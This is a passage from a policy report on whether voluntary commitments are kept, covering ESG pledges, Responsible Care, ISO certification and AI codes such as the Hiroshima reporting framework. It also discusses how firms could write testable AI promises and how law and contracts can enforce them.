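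A change in Britain allowed the researchers to test the legal explanation. In 2013 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, clarified that investors could consider ESG factors without breaching their duties to clients. British signatories then improved relative to British non-signatories. This is one event in one country, and the researchers could not single out a main cause. Still, it suggests that signing the same pledge can have different effects under different laws, so a finding about Japanese firms that adopted the Hiroshima code might not hold in Canada.

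The choice of measure may matter most in judging whether ESG pledges are kept. Kim and Yoon scored the same American funds with ratings from different agencies and found a correlation of only 0.07 between MSCI's and Sustainalytics' scores, so an investor could predict almost nothing about a fund's score from one agency by knowing its score from the other. *Decoupling in Sustainability Reporting* (Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán, 2025) reviewed 74 articles on the gap between what companies report and what they do, and found that researchers had measured it in many different ways.

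Studies that use ratings have mostly found favourable results for firms that made ESG pledges, while studies that use fines, loan records or verified emissions have mostly found unfavourable ones. One exception is Kim and Yoon, who used ratings and found no improvement. An evaluator of an AI code should similarly expect more favourable results from counting policies, as the Australian index largely does, than from counting upheld complaints.

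### Mandatory reporting in Britain

Since 2013, British law has required companies listed on the main stock exchanges to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule did not require companies to reduce them. Downar and colleagues (2021) found that the companies it covered then reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Saeri and colleagues cite this as evidence that behaviour changed once reporting became compulsory.

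The net-zero banks, by contrast, promised far more and did no better than banks that had promised nothing. One difference is that the reporting rule was mandatory, so it covered careless companies as well as careful ones and left less room for a selection effect. Another is that every company had to report the same quantity every year, which let investors and journalists compare them.

Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in the same year, which weakens the comparison because its effect has to be separated from that of the reporting rule. Listed companies also face scrutiny from investors and the press that a family-owned haulier does not, so a similar rule might have less effect on mid-sized firms.

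AI has no standard unit of measurement comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide in emissions reporting. Two firms that publish "error rates" for their assistants may define an error differently, and a law that only required them to publish the figure would produce numbers that nobody could compare. The EU's AI Act does not require firms to publish such figures. According to Saeri and colleagues, it requires companies to give notices to users and technical documents to regulators, but not to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create.

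### What exists on smaller firms

Nearly all this evidence concerns large organisations. Large investors were more likely than small ones to sign the responsible-investment principles, and the banks that joined the alliance were larger than those that did not. The Roundtable represents some of America's biggest companies.

Gibson Brandon and colleagues observed that more small investment managers signed over time, and suggested that many clients had begun to require it. These managers are the closest parallel to the claims firm, which may report on its AI because an insurer asks about it on a form. But the researchers did not publish a separate result for small managers, so it is unclear whether those that signed because a client required it invested any differently.

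Smaller companies appear in studies of banks mainly as borrowers. The European loan register includes any company whose credit from a bank exceeds €25,000, which is low enough to include a haulier that borrows to buy one lorry. *Walking the Talk?* (Bernad, De Haas and Rud, 2025) surveyed 644 chief executives and heads of credit at banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries, and combined their answers with surveys of 4,719 companies. Banks that had signed climate initiatives had greener lending practices than others, and their borrowers were more likely to make environmental investments.

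Bernad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the banks' commitments were sincere. They also found that environmentally minded companies preferred to borrow from nearby committed banks, so at least some of the difference existed before the loan. The banks, not the companies, had made the promise. None of these studies follows mid-sized companies from their own pledge to a measured result.

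### Writing a promise that someone can test

Outsiders can test a promise only if it names a quantity and a date. The five cases differ a good deal in this respect.

| Commitment | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for Responsible Investment | None | None, apart from a yearly report |
| Business Roundtable statement | None | None |
| Net-zero banks | Targets for industries that each bank chose | 2030 or sooner, then 2050 |
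| Company emissions targets | A cut that each company chose | 2020 |
| British reporting rule | Total emissions, with no required cut | Every year |

Researchers who studied the first two promises had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping them, and the Roundtable's critics and defenders decided differently. The emissions targets avoided this problem because they stated a quantity. The quantity does not have to be a percentage. "No refusal goes out without a human decision" sets the number of refusals sent without one at zero, so a single such letter could show that the promise was broken.

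None of the Hiroshima code's 11 actions sets a figure or a deadline. That is reasonable in a text meant for organisations of every size, but it leaves each firm to add its own. The haulier, as a deployer, might adopt action 2, on problems after release, like this:

> We monitor our recruitment software and deal with any problems promptly.

An invented version that someone could test might read:

> In each quarter of 2027, our personnel manager will reread 25 applications that the software ranked too low for an interview, mixed with 25 that it ranked highly, without seeing the rankings. By 31 January 2028 we will publish how many of the 100 low-ranked applicants should have had an interview. If there are more than five, we will stop using the rankings until the supplier has corrected the fault and we have repeated the check.

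At three minutes each, the 200 applications would take ten hours a year, which a company with 120 employees can manage. Hiding the rankings matters because a manager who knows the software rejected someone may look for reasons to agree with it. The date also prevents the haulier from dropping the subject unnoticed, as nearly a third of the companies with 2020 targets did. An applicant who reads the promise on the careers page can look for the figure in February 2028.

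The test would detect bad software but could not rank good products. If one in five of the applicants the software ranks low is suitable and wrongly rejected, the manager should find about 20 in the sample. If the manager finds five, the true rate could be anything from about 2% to 11%, so finding four the following year would not show an improvement.

A sample of 100 is also too small to show whether the software treats women or older drivers unfairly. The supplier can better test for that because it sees applications to many employers. The haulier could add a second promise to obtain the supplier's dated test results by 30 June 2027 or look for another product.

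A firm that expects outsiders to check a numerical promise will be tempted to choose a figure it can't miss. If the software's record already suggests that two in 100 is normal, a limit of five in 100 commits the haulier to very little. The haulier should therefore run the check once before choosing the limit, and publish that first result beside the promise.

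## Checking whether a code has consequences for firms that ignore it

If the haulier has not published its figure for wrongly rejected applicants by February 2028, a disappointed applicant might complain, but no outside body has the job of following up, because the haulier made the promise on its own careers page. A code could in principle fix this, because whoever runs it can check what members do and expel those that do nothing. Few AI codes work that way, and researchers disagree about whether they need to.

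### Codes as clubs

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan analysed clubs as a way to supply goods that members can share and outsiders can't use, such as a golf course. Potoski and Prakash (2013) apply this idea in *Green Clubs* to voluntary environmental programmes, where the shared good is the programme's reputation. Some customers would reward a cleaner factory but can't tell which factories are clean, and have little reason to trust a company's own account. If the programme's name reliably identifies clean factories, members earn customers' goodwill in return for paying to clean up.

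A programme's name can signal that its members are careful only if membership is hard to fake. The programme therefore needs rules that take effort to follow and what Potoski and Prakash call "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and penalties for members that ignore the rules. Without them, careless firms can join and enjoy the same reputation as careful ones. Once customers notice, the name loses its value and the careful firms get nothing for their effort.

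Customers can also undermine the bargain by praising certified suppliers and then buying from the cheapest one. The programme's operator can undermine it by relaxing the rules once the name is well known, or by tightening them once members have invested.

In *The strength of weakness*, Green (2015) uses the term "pseudo-clubs" for climate initiatives with fluid membership and small benefits. The Hiroshima reporting framework fits that description. An organisation joins by answering a questionnaire and can leave by not answering the next one. Anyone can read the reports, so the only benefit reserved for members is being listed as a participant.

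### The case for codes without penalties

Other scholars think this account overrates punishment. Before testing their argument, King and Lenox (2000) propose in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a trade association can embarrass a laggard in front of other chief executives without expelling it. They add that regular meetings can change what managers regard as normal and let companies copy methods that save money as well as reduce harm. Supporters of the UN Global Compact argue similarly when they call it a learning forum.

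Some firms also break their promises because they don't know how to keep them. Potoski and Prakash think this is especially likely among small firms that joined because a customer insisted. If the claims firm has not tested its assistant for bias because nobody there knows how, a worked example would help more than a threat of expulsion.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry ran a large code, Responsible Care, without penalties for more than a decade. Its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the code in 1989, after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

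Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. None of these practices specified how much pollution a company should cut. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox studied it.

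King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the US government's register of toxic releases, to which both members and non-members had to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and treated anything above the prediction as poor performance.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their study is therefore decent evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed members down.

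King and Lenox found that emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and that after 1990 improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, judging the programme by comparing members with non-members would miss a real benefit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, for example by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by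 4% a year.

The size of that estimate is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found increases of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. They also noted that King and Lenox's stricter test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed an effect in either direction. Neither study found that members cleaned up faster.

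King and Lenox contrast this record with that of the American nuclear industry, whose association also inspects its members. The association has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

The chemical industry later put part of that advice into practice by making outside audits compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

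These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they count against the view that adding audits makes a code work. One possible reason is that the auditors checked management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme without checking whether the company produces less waste.

Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo these audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council, as the association is now called, also reports that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017, a figure based only on its members' data.

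### ISO 14001 and pressure from the law

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 has a better record. Certified sites must review their environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems, and most pay an outside auditor to confirm that they do. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and measured how much time each spent in breach of the rules. After allowing for earlier compliance records and the possibility that better-run sites were more likely to seek certification, they concluded that certification improved compliance.

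Certification is open to any company, even one with a poor record. Potoski and Prakash suspect that audits discourage deliberate breaches and that the management system uncovers accidental ones, but they had no direct evidence of either.

The contrast with Responsible Care may come from what the researchers measured. The ISO 14001 study measured compliance with laws that government inspectors already enforced, and a better filing system helps a factory meet a permit deadline. Responsible Care was supposed to achieve reductions beyond what the law required, which inspectors did not enforce.

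In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) examined the role of inspectors at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had committed to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through.

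Self-regulation therefore seems to work best alongside enforcement, and worst with the companies that most need to change. This is discouraging for AI codes, because few regulators routinely inspect how a company of 180 people tests its software. The claims firm has some indirect exposure to enforcement, since its customers answer to insurance supervisors. The haulier has even less, unless a rejected applicant takes it to court.

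### Small firms with certificates

Iatridis, Kuznetsov and Whyman (2016), in *SMEs and Certified Management Standards*, provide rare evidence on smaller companies. They surveyed 489 small and medium-sized firms in the Athens region that held certificates for quality, environmental management, and health and safety. The 178 that replied reported how much they used the standards' documents in daily work and whether they rewrote them just before an audit. A firm that does so probably doesn't use the documents much.

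Firms that had held the certificates longer reported more commitment. More recent adopters were more likely to say they had responded to pressure from customers and markets, or to encouragement from governments and other institutions. Iatridis and colleagues conclude that a standard of this kind, without strict penalties, becomes less effective as more firms adopt it.

The evidence fits that conclusion but also fits others. Managers rated their own firms, although they did so anonymously. Firms certified for longer had also had more time to build the standards into their work, and those that did little may have dropped out, as with the UN Global Compact.

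Outright failure to follow a certified standard may also be common. *What drives the quality of certifiable management system standard*, a study of 201 Greek firms certified to the quality standard ISO 9001, found that 60% did not conform to its requirements. Michael Behnam and Tammy MacLean warn in *Where Is the Accountability in International Accountability Standards?* (2011) that formal adoption can give such firms a "credibility cover" that protects them from closer scrutiny. A customer who stops asking questions after seeing a certificate can be worse off than if the firm had no certificate.

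### What the AI codes can do to a firm that ignores them

The table applies the club test to the main AI codes and, for comparison, to a clause in a customer's contract.

| Instrument | What joining costs | Who checks conduct | What a firm can lose by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | A line in a policy | Nobody | Nothing |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Staff time every year | The OECD checks completeness, not accuracy | Its listing under the HAIP Brand |
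| Canada's generative AI code | A signature | Nobody routinely | Nothing that the code specifies |
| EU AI Pact | At least three pledges | Nobody | Nothing; the pledges are not legally binding |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A working management system and audit fees | A certification body | Its certificate |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Documented measures for the provider's models | The European Commission's AI Office | A simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act |
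| Contract clause | Whatever the customer asks for | The customer | The contract, and possibly damages |

#### Hiroshima: a rule that nobody seems to have used

The Hiroshima framework has more teeth on paper than most of these codes. OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied links that work. They may also ask for supporting evidence that they will not publish. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation can lose its place on the HAIP Brand page for any of four reasons:

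- It turns out not to be based in an eligible country.
- It has not completed a report for more than a year.
- It misses the deadline for supplying further information.
- It acted in a way that conflicts with its report, or knowingly gave inaccurate information.

The last reason comes closest to the penalty that club theory requires. But someone outside the OECD, such as an insurer that compared the claims firm's error rate with its own records, would have to discover the false statement.

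Checking whether a firm is late requires no investigation. Nine organisations on the OECD's public list had not renewed by 30 November 2026, and all were overdue. ABEJA was 12 days past the anniversary of its publication date, and West Lake was more than eight months past. Some of the nine may have new reports awaiting publication, but probably not all.

There is no public sign that the OECD has delisted any organization. All 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues counted in November 2025 are still on the list. The HAIP Brand page is separate from that list, so the OECD could remove a name there and leave the old report online.

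Keeping old reports online is useful for comparing them with later ones, but the list shows out-of-date and current reports in the same way.

#### ISO/IEC 42001: who audits, and what they look at

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors work for a certification body, a business that sells audits. A national accreditation body may have vetted that business, and ISO/IEC 42006, a standard published in 2025, sets out what the auditors must be able to do. The auditors first read the firm's documents, then interview staff and inspect records to see whether the firm follows its own system. They normally return every year for a shorter visit and repeat the full audit after three years. They can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the firm does not correct serious faults.

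The firm chooses and pays the certifier, which gives certifiers a reason not to be the strictest in the market. The firm also proposes the scope of the certification. The claims firm could certify "the use of AI in internal software development", which would cover its coding tool and a dozen engineers. The certificate would be genuine, but even an excellent auditor would not check any claim summaries.

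An insurer can guard against this by reading the scope on the certificate. If the scope omits the assistant, the certificate is irrelevant to the purchase. The insurer should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the firm lists the controls it uses from the standard and justifies leaving out the others.

#### The general-purpose code: penalties borrowed from law

The EU's code for general-purpose models has the most serious consequences behind it, but they come from the AI Act. The Commission can fine a provider that violates the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, whether or not the provider signed the code.

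Some mid-sized firms that can't sign the code will benefit from it indirectly. Its transparency chapter commits providers to document their models for the companies that build on them, so the claims firm may get better answers from its model provider than it could have negotiated itself.

### How a voluntary statement can become binding

A firm can choose whether to make a statement about its AI, but the law in many countries penalises false ones. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, took action against five companies over claims about the Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for American firms that received personal data from Europe. The FTC said one of them, EmpiriStat, had let its certification lapse but still described itself as a participant.

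A company that displayed the HAIP Brand two years after its last report would be doing something similar. But a regulator would struggle to prove the claim false as long as the OECD keeps lapsed organisations on its list. Removing them promptly would make the penalty for false claims easier to apply, without burdening firms that report on time.

Two recent cases concern claims about how well a product works. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure in future. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text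 as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing.

The claims firm sells a product similar to the one in the Texas case and also publishes an error rate. These cases could frighten its lawyer into deleting the number. A vague sentence about robust processes carries almost no legal risk, so firms have a legal incentive to give the answer that tells customers least. A better defence is to publish the method beside the figure, as Pieces had to agree to do. "Errors in 39 of 2,600 randomly chosen summaries" is much harder to challenge than "98.5% accurate", if the log supports it.

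EU consumer law makes a similar distinction. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it claims to have signed a code that it has not signed. Breaking a commitment in a code it did sign can also count as misleading if the business advertises that the code binds it and the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. A retailer that told shoppers its customer-service assistant followed a code could be liable for breaking a promise to label every AI reply, but probably not for failing to "promote trust". The directive protects consumers, so an insurer misled by the claims firm would have to rely on other law or on its contract.

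Contracts can make a code binding between two businesses without new legislation. An insurer could require the claims firm to keep up the practices described in its latest Hiroshima report and to give 30 days' notice before dropping any of them. The weekly check of 200 summaries would then be a contractual duty, and the insurer could claim damages or end the contract if the checks stopped.

Such a clause mainly helps the parties that sign it. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued Wal-Mart over its code of conduct for suppliers. A federal appeals court held that the code gave Wal-Mart the right to inspect the factories but did not oblige it to do so, and that the workers could not enforce the code. If the assistant wrongly advised the insurer to refuse a claim, the claimant would probably face a similar obstacle, unless the contract gave claimants rights of their own.

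### Stricter checks and smaller memberships

Each of these checks costs money, and the cost per employee is highest in small firms. Potoski and Prakash reported in 2005 that setting up and auditing an ISO 14001 system cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per site. A company with 180 people on one site would have paid about $140 per employee even at $25,000, while a site with 2,000 people would have paid $50 per employee at $100,000.

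An audit requirement can change which firms are on a code's register. Suppose 100 firms belong to a code, of which 40 test their AI carefully and 60 do not. The code then requires an audit. Ten of the careful firms leave because they can't afford it, and five of the careless ones pass by preparing good paperwork.

| | Members | Careful members | Share of members that are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
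| Before the audit rule | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| After the audit rule | 35 | 30 | 86% |

An insurer can now rely on the register far more than before. The ten careful firms that left, most of which will be small, are worse off because insurers can't tell them apart from the 55 careless firms that also left. A ministry that judges the code by its number of members would call the change a disaster, since 65 of the 100 have left.

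A large membership has some value, because customers learn to recognise a name they see often. But Potoski and Prakash note that joining a programme does not mark a firm as a leader if everybody joins. They describe offering several levels as one way to ease this trade-off. LEED, an American certification scheme for green buildings, has four, from Certified to Platinum. The Hiroshima list could similarly distinguish an unaudited report from one with outside evidence for particular answers. The claims firm could start at the cheaper level and pay for an audit when a customer made it worthwhile.

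### Proposals and the objections to them

Bogen and colleagues propose that each report state whether outsiders have audited any part of it and, if so, who they were, when they did it and what they found. Firms would not have to buy an audit, and a firm without one could answer "no". Publishing the findings matters most, because otherwise a company could cite a favourable certificate with a very narrow scope.

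Ema and colleagues agree that somebody should verify the information in the reports, but suggest that audits might work better outside the Hiroshima framework. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor could do the work under ISO/IEC 42001 or an insurer's contract and the company could summarise the result in its report.

Bogen and colleagues also suggest a minimum set of answers that every report should contain, and that new reports could be issued after a major change or incident instead of on a fixed yearly cycle. Reporting after major changes suits downstream firms, because an insurer needs to know within weeks if the laboratory has replaced the model behind the assistant. However, the claims firm would have to decide what counts as major, and would have an incentive to avoid classifying anything that way.

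Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that asking for too much detail may put off smaller companies. A short list of minimum answers would reduce that risk. For a firm like the claims firm, it might contain the latest test result, the number of incidents and the name of whoever can stop a release.

Giving firms credit for their reports in procurement would provide the reward that club theory calls for, if buyers read the reports. The Greek survey suggests a risk, since firms that adopted standards under outside pressure tended to do so later and with less commitment. A ministry that awards points for appearing on the OECD list will mostly add names to the list. It would do better to award points for answers its own staff can check, such as a fault log that matches the ministry's complaints.

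Rankings provoke the strongest resistance. When Ema and colleagues showed evaluation criteria and a sample ranking to reporting companies and officials in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. The researchers came to share much of this concern. They warned that companies would write reports to raise their scores, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. They also thought a single scale would ignore differences between industries and cultures. Some participants wanted a culture that credits companies for reporting at all and does not penalize them for it.

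The objection to ranking is strong while participation is voluntary, because a company that expects a low rank can stay away. Ranking Microsoft above a Korean school would also help nobody. But the companies in the discussion had an obvious interest in avoiding comparison, while customers choosing between suppliers benefit from it. One participant did accept that the framework might need some consistency to remain credible. Bogen and colleagues propose a milder alternative, in which readers can filter reports by an organisation's size and role. An insurer could then compare the claims firm's answers with those of two rivals.

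The OECD could also start by enforcing the rule it already has, marking reports more than a year old as overdue and removing the organisation from the HAIP Brand page after a reminder and a few months' grace. This would require no audit or judgement about quality, so the objections to rankings would not apply. Customers would not learn whether a report was true, but they would know which organisations were still willing to sign one.
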